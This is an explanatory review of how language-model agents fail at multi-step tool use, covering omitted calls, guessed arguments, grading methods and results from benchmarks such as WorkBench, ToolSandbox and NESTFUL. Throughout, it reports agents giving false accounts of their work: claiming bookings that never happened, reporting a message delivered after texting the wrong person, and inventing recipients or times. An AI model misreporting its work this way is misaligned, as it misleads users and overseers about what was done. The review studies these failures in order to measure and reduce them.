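# Multi-step planning failures in language-model tool use: omitted tool calls, unchained lookups and false claims of completion

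## How a language model plans and makes tool calls

Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets a language model take actions it cannot take by generating text alone, such as sending an email or searching a calendar. Developers give the model descriptions of functions, and ordinary software runs whichever function the model requests. Many everyday requests need several calls that depend on one another. The model can omit a needed step, fail to pass a value from one step to the next, or end with a message describing work that never happened. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on such failures, found substantial progress on single-turn tool use. It also found that success on individual sub-tasks does not reliably carry over to whole tasks, and that failures compound as tasks get longer.

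### The loop

A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. The harness is the software around the model that offers the tools, runs the calls and returns the results. An agent is a language model running in a loop inside a harness.

The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and each tool's name, description and arguments. The model generates text. If that text has the form of a tool call, the harness extracts the function name and arguments, runs the function, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which generates text again. These steps repeat until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a call, which the harness shows to the user.

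Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and the result of a call, but not the code that produces the result. The documentation describes the harness as a loop that continues as long as the model stops to request a tool. The loop ends if the model stops for any other reason, such as reaching its limit on output length.

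Any plan in this loop is text that the model has written along the way, since there is no separate planner. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents on office tasks, used a prompt with an instruction to write a "Thought" about previous and subsequent steps before each action. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an "update_plan" tool, which the model can use to record and revise a task plan. But the basic loop does not compare the next call with the plan, so the model can skip a step it wrote down.

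Earlier results stay available to the model, at least for a while. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, with each new result added at the end. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version only when it grows past a set length. So a model that uses the wrong address in a run of five or six calls usually has the right one in its prompt.

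The final reply deserves the most attention because users rely on it and the basic loop doesn't check it. Bolin gives the example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", a message that ends the turn whether or not the file exists. The WorkBench prompt lists "Final Answer" as one of the permitted actions, alongside sending an email and deleting a calendar event. The model generates its account of the work in the same way as it generates everything else. A developer can add a check that compares this account with the calls that the harness ran.

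### One request, five calls

Take the request "Email Sarah the budget report and book half an hour with her on Thursday." It names two actions, but an agent needs five calls to fulfil it:

| Call | What it needs from other calls | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Find the address | nothing | Sarah's email address |
| Find the report | nothing | the budget report |
| Send the email | the address, the report | a confirmation |
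| Check the calendar | nothing | the free times on Thursday |
| Book the meeting | the address, a free time | a confirmation |

These are the required calls, the ones the agent must make to fulfil the request, whether or not the user mentions them. Here the user asks for the sending and the booking but leaves out the three lookups, as people do when they talk to a competent assistant.

The table can also be drawn as a graph, with each call as a node and an arrow from one call to another wherever the second needs a value that the first returns. Each arrow represents a data dependency, and the example has four. Arrows run from the address lookup to both the email and the booking, from the report lookup to the email, and from the calendar check to the booking.

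Lu, Liu and Dong (2025), in *OrchDAG*, formally define this object as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its arrows never form a loop. A planned call can hold a placeholder such as "$2.outputkey1", which stands for a field in the output of task 2. They deliberately gave matching fields different names, because the names often differ in real tools. In WorkBench, for example, the directory lookup returns an "email_address", the function that sends mail takes a "recipient", and the function that creates an event takes a "participant_email". The model has to infer that all three are the same string.

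No arrow connects the email with the booking, so the agent may do either first. *ParaAgent* (2026) distinguishes hard edges, where one tool requires a value or a state that another produces, from soft edges, where an order is usual but optional. Its panel of language models accepted 147,503 edges in a library of about 50,000 tools, and 43,087 of them were hard. Some calls need no value from an earlier call but still fail unless a required state is in place, such as a device being switched on. This requirement is called a precondition, and the example with Sarah has none.

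A model can make many individual tool calls correctly and still fail to produce a correct graph. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward that ignored the links between tools. It got about 60% of individual steps right but produced no complete graph correctly.

### What can go wrong on the graph

An omitted call is a missing node, meaning a required call that the agent never makes. Suppose the agent finds Sarah's address, finds the report, sends it, and searches Thursday's calendar, where 14:00 is free. It then replies, "I've sent Sarah the report. You are free at 14:00 on Thursday, but I have not booked anything." The agent made the earlier calls correctly but omitted the booking call.

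In an unchained lookup, the arrow is missing because the agent guesses an argument that should come from an earlier lookup, or copies it from the wrong place. Suppose this time that the agent makes all five calls and the directory returns sarah.haddad@atlas.com, but the agent sends the email to sarah@example.com. A list of the functions that ran would not show the error. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a plan handles two images, a poster and a chart, and feeds each to the tool meant for the other. Each step looks sensible by itself, so the paper argues that a checker has to look at the connections between steps.

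Missing tool calls and missing edges often occur together. If the agent skips the calendar lookup and books 10:00 anyway, the run lacks both the lookup's node and the edge that would have supplied the start time, so the time is a guess. *DiG-Plan* (2026) tags the two errors separately in 334 graphs predicted by a research planner, and finds missing edges in 82.9% of them and missing tools in 76.9%. Its repair step cannot restore an edge between tools that are absent from the graph. The overlap is expected, but the rates come from one planner on deliberately compositional problems, so they are weak evidence about commercial agents.

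A false report is a different sort of failure because it occurs in the reply. If the run without a booking had made the same calls but ended with "I've sent Sarah the report and booked half an hour with her on Thursday at 14:00," the reply would have reported the booking node as done when it never ran.

Two terms help here, since they come apart in practice:

- An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do.
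- A false success is a claim of completion in a run that the environment's final state shows to have failed.

The invented booking is both a false success and an overclaim. If an agent sends last year's budget report and announces that Sarah has the report, that is a false success but not an overclaim, because the agent did make the calls it describes. The reverse also happens. An agent might write "I checked your calendar" without having checked and book a slot that happened to be free, so the final state is correct even though the statement is false.

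An honest failure is a failed run in which the agent says that it did not finish. The first run above is an example, because the agent says "I have not booked anything". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes honest failures from false successes among failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. "Your refund of $245 has been processed" counts as a false success if no refund went through, and "I'm unable to apply that override" counts as an honest failure.

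### Three ways to grade a run

To count these failures, researchers must determine what happened in each run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (the full record of messages and calls) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). An agent can close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Grading methods differ mainly in which of these they examine, and all produce some wrong verdicts. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks and found that the official verdict was wrong in 92 of them.

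**Matching calls against a reference list.** The benchmark's designers list the correct calls, and a program checks the record for them. *T1-Bench* (2026) passes a conversation only if every reference call appears with all its parameters and the outputs match exactly. This method is good at locating faults, and in the example it would identify the missing booking. But it also fails an agent that takes a different valid route, such as finding Sarah's address in an old email instead of the directory. Anthropic's advice is "to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

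The method can be too lenient as well. The pass rule in T1-Bench asks whether the reference calls are present and ignores what else is there, so an agent that made all of them and then emailed the report to a stranger would pass. (The benchmark does report precision, which falls with extra calls, as a separate figure.)

**End-state grading** ignores the path and compares the final state of the databases with the correct one. The clearest example is WorkBench, for which Styles and colleagues built a sandbox of five databases: a calendar with 300 events, 500 emails, 500 records of website visits, 200 customers and 300 project tasks. Agents read and change them through 26 tools. The 690 tasks come from 69 templates, ten from each, and every template has a function that computes what the databases should contain after a correct run. Tasks take up to 12 actions, and 210 of the 690 need tools from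 more than one domain, as the request about Sarah does.

WorkBench judges a run by its end state, so an agent can make a mistake, correct it and still pass. In one example, the agent tries to create a task on the "Front End" board, gets an error because the board is named "Front end", and tries again with the correct capitalization. That run passes, though a check that required an exact match of calls could fail it. Comparing end states also detects side effects, which are unwanted changes such as an email sent to the wrong person. A failed run that changes nothing has no side effect.

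The method cannot detect anything that leaves no trace in the databases. Styles and Miller (2026) acknowledge in *WorkBench Revisited* that it cannot grade requests that are only for information. It also has trouble grading inaction. In 122 of the 690 tasks, the correct outcome is no change, for instance when the user wants a meeting only if there has been none in the past week, and there has already been one. An agent that replied without looking anything up would pass all 122. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a real case of this in tau2-bench. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the expected result was an unchanged database.

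The answer key can also be wrong. WorkBench could mark a correct chart as a failure because its filename ended in a different date from the one in the key. This problem affected 56 tasks until Styles and Miller corrected it.

A grader's results depend heavily on how much of the state it compares. Some benchmarks check only that the goal was met, such as that Sarah has the report or that the meeting exists. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures what such checks miss. For each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, it lists the changes the user has authorised and counts every other successful change as collateral damage. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorised change. The figure falls to 4.1% when ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first, are excluded. Comparing the whole state, as WorkBench does, catches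 an extra email or a stray booking, but it also tends to fail runs over harmless differences. Vaghasiya and colleagues saw another benchmark, BFCL, fail runs over punctuation.

The third option is an **LLM judge**, another language model that is asked whether the run succeeded. In *OfficePrism* (2026), the judge receives the complete record, including tool results and the final reply, along with the outcomes the task requires, and decides on each outcome in turn. A judge can handle cases the other methods cannot, such as a question that changes no data or a misleading reply. But it may accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done, and its verdicts can be unreliable. On one benchmark in the audit, the official judge and the experts disagreed on 29 of 95 tasks.

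The three faulty runs show how differently the methods behave:

| Faulty run | Matching calls | End state | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No booking, and the reply admits it | fails it | fails it | should fail it and can note the honesty |
| Report goes to a guessed address | fails it only if the match includes argument values | fails it and counts a side effect | may miss it, since a send did occur |
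| No booking, but the reply claims one | fails it | fails it | may believe the reply |

The first and last runs contain the same calls and leave the same databases, so neither matching nor end-state grading can distinguish them, even though one user knows there is no meeting and the other expects to meet Sarah at 14:00. Measuring false reports requires checking both what happened in each run and what the agent said. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* takes the runs that the benchmark marked as failed and searches their closing messages for phrases that claim completion.

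## Steps the request does not mention: skipped lookups and unmet preconditions

A real test of GPT-4 gives a simple example of a skipped lookup, similar to the invented address in the example with Sarah. In 2024 Styles and colleagues gave GPT-4 a WorkBench task that involved forwarding an email about a staff roster to a colleague called Fatima. The agent found the right email but forwarded it to fatima@example.com. It had a tool for finding her address in the company directory, fatima.khan@atlas.com, but guessed instead. Styles and colleagues report that GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and often failed to find the right address when a request gave only a name. Models have since improved sharply on WorkBench, as Styles and Miller found when they reran it on 24 models, and wrong addresses have nearly disappeared there.

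### How a guess gets into a tool call

The forwarding tool takes two arguments, an email's ID and a recipient. The tool's description labels both optional, but a forwarded email needs a recipient. When GPT-4 wrote the call, it had the ID from a search but only the name "fatima" for the recipient. It could have looked up the address in the directory first, but it could also invent one, because a language model can always produce a plausible address.

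The format check accepted "fatima@example.com" because the description gives the recipient's type as a string, which means any text. A harness that checks only types would accept it even if it didn't look like an email address.

GPT-4 may also have imitated the tool's description, in which a sample call forwards a message to jane@example.com and returns "Email forwarded successfully." Its guess follows the same pattern with a different name, whereas the company's real addresses have a first name, a dot and a surname. The directory tool comes last in the list of tools, and the sample call in its description uses a slightly different function name from the real one, neither of which would have helped GPT-4 use it. Nobody has shown that the forwarding sample caused the guess. Programmers often use example.com as a dummy domain, so GPT-4 had seen it many times in training, and Styles and colleagues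 did not run a version without the samples.

Rerunning the task would not easily have fixed this either. Styles and colleagues raised GPT-4's score from 43% to 49% by repeating a task, up to five times, whenever the agent left out the keyword that marks an action. That works because a program can detect the missing keyword. A call with a guessed address is well formed, so it doesn't trigger a retry.

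Skipping a lookup is sometimes harmless. In *TOOLSANDBOX*, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) tested models as assistants on a simulated phone and noticed that the larger ones tended to supply the coordinates of famous places from memory, while smaller ones were more likely to call the search tool. Memory is fine for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose location is fixed, but not for the current time, which GPT-4o made up in one run instead of calling the clock. Memory also fails for a colleague's address when the colleague and company are fictional, because the address appears nowhere in the training data. The model needs the lookup whenever a value is private or changes, but the request doesn't mark which values those are.

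### User IDs and invented recipients

Many workplace apps identify people by internal codes that can't be guessed. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents 173 tasks built around such apps, including Slack, Instagram, Notion and the office suite Lark. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools.) Real accounts are private and awkward to test on, so the researchers wrote simulated versions of the apps and filled them with users, chats and calendars.

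The way they wrote the tasks makes unmentioned lookups unavoidable. They started from a chain of tool calls and had a language model draft a request that the chain would fulfil. Then they removed details that people usually omit, such as a coworker's user ID, as long as the agent could recover them from the apps. Human annotators cut anything else the agent could work out with its tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with an LLM judge accepting an average of 38.7% of each task's checkpoints. GPT-5 came second with 37.0%. On a separate measure based on changes in the apps, both scored about 41.5%. Complete success was much rarer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on only about a tenth of the tasks. The judge's decisions matched those of human reviewers on 91.5% of 970 checkpoints. The judge sometimes penalised an agent for using an alternative tool, so the true scores may be slightly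 higher.

Wang and colleagues describe two failures where the agent skipped a lookup. In one, the user wants to schedule a review meeting with a colleague called Zhao as the host. The agent has Zhao's phone number, but the calendar tool requires his or her user ID, and a separate tool converts phone numbers into user IDs. Weaker models often skip the conversion. They put the phone number in the ID field or make up an ID, and the run ends in an error or stops.

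In the other case, the user is unwell and asks the agent to send a polite message to a supervisor, Song Ke, requesting leave, without saying which app to use. Song Ke's user ID is in Lark, so an agent that searched for it would find both the right app and the right person. Instead the agent sent the message through WeCom, a different office messenger, to a recipient it had invented, and then stopped. The message was on topic, so a user who saw only its text would have no reason to think that Song Ke never got it.

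These cases come from a sample of failed runs, and Wang and colleagues give no rates for them. They say that three recurring patterns, these two and the loss of information over long conversations, account for most complete failures. It is therefore unclear how many of the missing points are due to skipped lookups and how many to other causes, such as long documents, which the agents also handled badly.

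### The same lookup, ten times over

A single failed run also leaves it unclear whether the model always skips a lookup or just did so once. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, with tools that always return the same result for the same input. In one task, which is close to the case of Fatima, the agent has to find Alice's email address and send her a message about a meeting, so a correct run has two calls, a contact lookup and a send.

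Yagubyan compares a model's runs by their lists of tool names. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan divides the smallest number of changes that turns one list into the other by the length of the longer list, then subtracts the result from 1. Identical lists score 1. If one run looks Alice up before sending and another sends without the lookup, the lists differ by one call out of two and the pair scores 0.5. If one of ten runs skipped the lookup and the other nine matched, 9 of the 45 pairs would score 0.5 and the rest 1, so the average would be 0.90.

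The group of four retrieval tasks that includes Alice's averaged 0.89. This average can't be used to estimate how often models skip a simple lookup, because Yagubyan gives no separate score for the Alice task and the other three can vary for harmless reasons, such as an extra search. The measure would also give a perfect score to a model that skipped the lookup every time.

The Alice task is easier than the WorkBench one in an important respect, because its wording names the lookup. Another of the 19 tasks tells the agent to email Alice if the weather is cold, without saying that it needs her address. That task's group of four multi-tool tasks averaged 0.90, so there is no sign that the unmentioned lookup made the models less consistent, but a problem in one task could easily be hidden in the average.

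Consistency did go along with success. Across all tasks, 77.1% of runs were correct. The combinations of model and task with a similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the rest. Differences in arguments, by contrast, did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That seems right for search phrases and the wording of messages. It would be a mistake to extend it to recipients, where a small difference sends the message to someone else. (Yagubyan's own marking scheme for the Alice task checks the address.)

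The six models date from the period between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may well do better. But across 15 agents and two benchmarks, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes consistency between runs.

### When the phone has no signal

Users also leave preconditions out of their requests. Someone who asks an assistant to text a friend will not mention that cellular service is off, and may not know it. In ToolSandbox, 192 of the 1,032 scenarios involve a precondition of this kind.

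In the simplest ones, the agent calls the tool that sends messages and gets a connection error, because cellular service is off. It has to work out what the error means, switch the service on and send the message again. A harder version adds low-battery mode, which blocks the switch. The run should then go like this:

1. The agent tries to send the message and gets a connection error.
2. It tries to switch on cellular service and gets a permission error.
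3. It turns off low-battery mode.
4. It switches on cellular service, this time successfully.
5. It sends the message.

The agent has to keep track of two unfinished steps while it handles a third, then return to them in the right order. GPT-4 lost track in one such run, which needed the phone's location. It turned off low-battery mode, then requested the location again without first switching on the location service. Such detours lengthen runs, and GPT-4 averaged 19.5 messages in the precondition scenarios, including those from the user and the tools, compared with 13.0 across the whole benchmark.

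To score a run, Lu and colleagues wrote a list of milestones for each scenario, such as "cellular service is on" and "the message is in the database", along with the order in which they must occur. A run gets a score for how closely it matches each milestone, so an agent can earn partial credit without finishing. These are the results for six of the thirteen models, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | All scenarios | Preconditions | Converting values | Missing tool |
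|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 84.0 | 76.6 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 82.6 | 70.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 65.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 84.5 | 65.5 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 70.5 | 51.6 | 76.2 |

"Converting values" covers tasks such as turning "this Friday" into a date, which often takes a lookup. In the "missing tool" scenarios, the agent cannot complete the request because the researchers have withheld a tool it needs.

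In the precondition column, GPT-4 scored 13 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, and Claude 3 Opus scored 10 points below the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. These lower scores came from parallel calls. Some models can request several tool calls at once, which saves time when the calls are independent, as with the weather in two cities. GPT-4 and Opus also did this when one call depended on another. In one run, GPT-4 tried to look up a holiday and got a connection error because Wi-Fi was off. It then requested two calls together, one to switch on Wi-Fi and one to repeat the search. It had identified the right step but missed that the search depended on it, which on the graph is a missing edge rather than a missing node.

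How much this lowers a model's score depends on the harness. Lu and colleagues chose to make such conflicts fail every time, following Murphy's law. GPT-4's search might well have worked under a harness that ran the two calls in the order they appeared, so the drop is real but probably larger than many users would have seen in practice. Even in 2024, the drop was not universal among capable models, since GPT-4o had the best overall score and scored 84.0 on preconditions.

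In Lu and colleagues' table, all six models scored higher on tasks with preconditions than they did overall, and at least as high as on tasks with several calls in general. These results suggest that preconditions are less difficult than the paper implies when it counts them among the problems that challenge even the best models.

### A step that the instructions spell out

In ToolSandbox, an agent typically discovers a precondition when a call fails. Meeting a precondition ought to be easier if the instructions state it in advance. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), from researchers at Amazon and three universities, tests this with a simulated home assistant that has 86 functions. The agent's instructions say that before setting a light's colour, it must check whether the light is on and turn it on if it isn't.

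One user asks for an orange bathroom light. The agent should look up the user's devices, switch on light number 12 and then set its colour. The tested agents looked up the devices but tried to set the colour without switching on the light, so the function call failed. The same happened with other functions that require a device to be on, such as making a phone call.

On conversations that require the switching-on step, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning was right 68.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 89.5%. The comparison is shaky because the researchers ran only 50 of their 300 conversations to limit the cost, and the percentages match 13 and 17 successes out of 19. Still, even a few omissions are notable when the prompt states the rule and following it takes one call.

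The rule may have been easy to overlook in such a long prompt. The function descriptions run to about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and general guidelines add another 19,000. The study doesn't test a shorter prompt, so this is only a guess.

It does test another distraction, a notice about related functions that successful calls returned in some runs. After setting a temperature, for example, the agent read that it could also adjust brightness. When the user later asked for the kitchen light at 20% brightness, the agent called the brightness function without first switching on the light. Accuracy on these conversations fell from 50% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning, and from 25% to 12.5% without it. These figures are all multiples of one eighth, which again suggests very few runs. If the effect holds up, a tool can cause an omission by suggesting the next call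 too early.

### Errors that help and guesses that pass

With both the orange light and the email to Fatima, the agent left out a call that the request did not mention. Setting the colour of a light that is off produces an error, and the agent can respond by switching the light on. But forwarding an email to an invented address may produce the same confirmation as forwarding it to the right one. A real mail server might report later that the address does not exist, but the agent has usually finished by then. If the address belongs to a stranger, there will be no report.

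ToolSandbox's "missing tool" scenarios show what happens when no tool returns an error. In one of them, the agent can calculate the difference between two times but can't look up the current time. It should tell the user that it can't answer. Instead, GPT-4 made up the current time and passed it to the calculator, which accepts any number. Five of the six models in the table scored lower on these scenarios than on the precondition scenarios, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60 points lower.

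The size of that gap is partly due to the scoring. A single forbidden call reduces the score in a "missing tool" scenario to zero, whereas a run that mishandles a precondition still gets partial credit. A high score in "missing tool" scenarios is also ambiguous. Mistral 7B, a small model that struggled to make tool calls at all, scored 76.8 because an agent that rarely calls a tool will rarely call it with an invented value.

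Whether a missing step causes an error depends more on what the tool checks than on whether the step was a lookup or a change of state. Putting Zhao's phone number in the user ID field can cause an error because the calendar tool requires an ID that exists. In a similar case in *Beyond Perfect APIs*, the user wants to watch a film on the bedroom TV. The agent tries to look up the user's devices, but the lookup fails because of a database problem. The agent then guesses device numbers, and the tool rejects each guess because no such device is available. If one of the numbers had existed, the agent might have started the film on someone else's television.

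The agent also has to respond to an error with the right fix. In another run from the same study, the user wanted to text the last person who had messaged them. The agent could not retrieve the message history, so it texted the first person in the contact list and reported that the message had been delivered.

### Making a wrong value fail

The most direct change these cases suggest is for tools to stop accepting arbitrary text as a recipient. If the forwarding tool had required an employee ID and rejected IDs that were not in the directory, the guess about Fatima would have produced an error, which could have prompted GPT-4 to look her up. A stricter harness could accept only an ID that an earlier call in the same run had returned. Neither rule suits every tool, since people also write to addresses outside their company.

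No study here directly compares free text with checked identifiers, but the closest evidence suggests that strict format rules lower accuracy. Some functions in *Beyond Perfect APIs* accept only special formats, such as an order number that begins with the name of the shipping company. Across ten models, average accuracy was 66.3% without these rules and 58.5% with them, partly because agents passed "16" where the tool required "UPS-16". An identifier that the agent can copy unchanged from a lookup should prevent most of these errors, because the agent doesn't have to assemble it.

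Ordinary type labels seem to matter less. When Lu and colleagues removed them from ToolSandbox's tool descriptions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 63.1 to 54.4 and GPT-4o's from 75.0 to 71.9, but Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 64.5 to 68.7. This is unsurprising because a label such as "string" fits a phone number, a user ID and an invented address equally well.

### Better descriptions and fewer tools

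A developer could also remove the sample address from the forwarding tool's description and state there that the recipient must come from the directory. This takes almost no work, so it seems worth doing even though nobody has measured the effect. Evidence on tool descriptions in general is mixed. In ToolSandbox, removing the explanations of the arguments lowered GPT-4's score from 62.5 to 58.1 but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 63.2 to 66.7.

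Wang and colleagues tested the opposite change and added documentation. They gave agents "skills", which are documents that explain how to use a particular app, for Lark and for the social network Rednote. One set consisted of the most popular documents from users of OpenClaw, an agent framework. The researchers refined a second set by hand, with fuller descriptions of the tools and their arguments. The table gives the results for three models with and without the refined documents, as percentages on the measure that looks at changes in the apps:

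| Model | Lark, without | Lark, with | Rednote, without | Rednote, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6 | 78.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.2 | 78.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.3 | 43.1 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

On Lark, the refined documents helped all three models by 6 to 9 points. On Rednote, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling. Every Rednote score is a multiple of 1/64, and Claude's fell by only 2/64, which could be chance. The popular OpenClaw documents also helped all three models on Lark, but made all three slightly worse on Rednote. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so these results don't show whether the agents skipped fewer lookups. As the orange light example shows, an agent can have the right instruction in its prompt and still not follow it.

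Offering fewer tools is another option, and it helps some models. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the tools from the apps that a task required, its score for changes in the apps rose from 29.3% to 46.2%. Qwen3.5-Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 gained about 4 points each, while Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1 or 2. However, someone has to know in advance which apps a task requires, and the agent in the Song Ke case failed to find that out.

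### Errors that name the next step

An error message is most useful when it includes the fix, as the WorkBench error about the "Front End" board did by giving the correct name. ToolSandbox's errors also describe the problem, which may partly explain why models did fairly well on preconditions, but Lu and colleagues did not test vaguer messages.

Hints are less reliable. *Beyond Perfect APIs* includes errors that only hint at a workaround, such as a message that weather data for Paris is unavailable but other regions are accessible. An LLM judge rated the agents' responses from 1 to 5. The average was 2.77 for these errors and 3.72 for plain system failures, where the agent only has to report the problem. Reasoning models did better than average. Given the Paris error, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B offered to check Lyon or Marseille, while the ordinary version told the user to try again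 later. When an agent skips a lookup, the developer knows which tool supplies the missing value and can name it in the error instead of hinting.

### Asking the user

Sometimes the tool results do not determine which value to use and the agent has to ask the user, but instructing it to ask is not enough. Every agent in ToolSandbox had a short prompt with the instruction "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions", followed by advice to ask when a request was ambiguous. The agents that invented timestamps had this prompt, and so did GPT-4o when a user wanted a reminder tied to a particular branch of Whole Foods. The search returned several locations, and GPT-4o took the first one without asking. Lu and colleagues did not test the agents without the instruction, so it may have prevented other guesses. They also had the models write out their reasoning before each call,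 which changed the scores of four models by less than one point.

An agent may also need the user's permission to meet a precondition. Someone whose phone is nearly dead may prefer to keep low-battery mode on and send the text later. ToolSandbox avoids the issue by instructing its simulated user to let the agent change such settings. A real assistant can't assume it has that permission, and asking first seems the safer default when a setting affects more than the task at hand.

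The agent also needs to be able to tell when to ask a question, which depends on what its lookups return. Suppose the company has two employees called Fatima. If the directory returns only the first match, the result looks the same as it would with one Fatima, and an agent that looks up the address can still write to the wrong person. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) explains that an agent with such a tool can never rule out a second match, so a strict standard would have it ask every time. If the tool returns all the matches, or one match and the total number, the agent can go ahead when there is one Fatima and ask when there are two.

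## Carrying results from one call to the next

An agent that makes the right lookup still has to use the result, as the email to sarah@example.com showed. Two calls are nested when one needs data returned by the other. Song, Tang and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, where the agent has to retrieve a package ID before it can fetch the delivery status with it.

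### How one call refers to another

In the basic loop, the model reads a result in the conversation and writes the value out again in its next call. Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, a benchmark from IBM Research, use variables instead. Each call has a label, and a later call can refer to that label and to the name of an output field. One task asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster, 3.4 feet on a side. Shortened a little, the correct answer looks like this:

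```
var_0:  square_area(3.4)
var_1:  divide($var_0.result$, 2)
var_2:  divide($var_1.result$, pi)
var_3:  sqrt($var_2.result$)
```

When the harness runs the calls, it replaces `$var_0.result$` with the poster's area, 11.56, and continues down the list until the last call returns 1.3564. The chain can break in several places:

- The model puts the calls in the wrong order. If it takes the square root before dividing by pi, every call runs and the answer comes out as about 0.77.
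- It refers to the wrong variable. If the third call uses `$var_0.result$`, the model has skipped the halving, and the circle's radius is 1.92 feet, too big for the poster.
- It names the wrong field. NESTFUL's maths tools return a "result", but a tool from its coding half returns an "output_0". A field that doesn't exist causes an error. A field that exists but holds something else, such as a colleague's private address instead of the work one, does not.
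- It works out the value in its head and writes 5.78 where the reference should be. That is harmless here because 5.78 is correct. It is risky with harder sums, and with an email address it is simply a guess.

### NESTFUL's design and early scores

NESTFUL has 1,861 tasks. Of these, 1,415 are word problems from an older dataset, MathQA. They take 5.1 calls on average and draw on 40 tools. The other 446 tasks draw on more than 880 ordinary Python functions and take about two calls each. Every tool has working code, so a program can run the model's calls and compare the last result with the right answer.

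The two main scores use two of the grading methods described earlier. Full accuracy requires the exact reference sequence, while the win rate counts every task in which all the calls run and produce the right answer, even if the sequence differs from the reference. For both scores, the model has to write the whole sequence before any call runs, as *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) points out, so a model that names the wrong field never sees the error.

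In the original tests, from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 tied for the highest win rate, 60%. GPT-4o matched the reference sequence on 28% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3 on 29%. Among the other models, size did not predict win rate well. With three worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 405B won 14% of tasks, while Hammer2.0-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, won 25%. Several models built specifically for tool calling won less than 5%.

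The four best models solved around 75% of tasks with a single data dependency, but their scores fell sharply when there were two or more. They also did worse when one call needed the outputs of two others. For example, the question "What is the difference between the squares of 4 and 3?" takes two calls to the same function, and only the labels distinguish them. If the model swaps the labels in the subtraction, it gets −7 instead of 7.

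Some of the difficulty came from the notation. Basu and colleagues believe that none of the open models had trained on these labels, and DeepSeek-V3's win rate rose from 43% to 60% when it saw three examples instead of one. They also ran a few models one call at a time, so the models could read each result and didn't need labels. Mixtral-8x22B's win rate rose from 7% to 30% and DeepSeek-V3's from 43% to 46%, while Hammer2.0-7b's fell from 16% to 7%. So the notation greatly lowered Mixtral's win rate but accounts for few of DeepSeek-V3's failures.

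Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, found a similar effect on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. Adding a set of instructions to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.3 points, but most of that gain came from formatting. It shrank to 3.7 points when the scorer also accepted calls that labelled the function "function_name" instead of "name".

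### Newer results on the same benchmark

In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report NESTFUL scores for three models from early 2026. Given three examples, GPT-5.4 had a win rate of 68%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. These scores are at most 8 points higher than GPT-4o's from about a year and a half earlier. WorkBench scores improved far more over a similar period.

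Small models show where the difficulty lies. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, gave Qwen3-8B a score of 0.98 out of 1 for choosing the right functions, but it won only 34.5% of tasks. It knew which tools to use and then connected them wrongly. (Comparisons between these two studies are unsafe. In Jin and colleagues' results GPT-5.4 scored only 0.80 for choosing functions, and it is hard to believe that it is worse at this than an 8-billion-parameter model.)

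Training on chains of calls helps a lot. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the basic version of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for a valid format, correct tool names and arguments, calls that run without error, and a correct final answer. The trained model reached 75% on NESTFUL, above the scores that Jin and colleagues report for much larger models.

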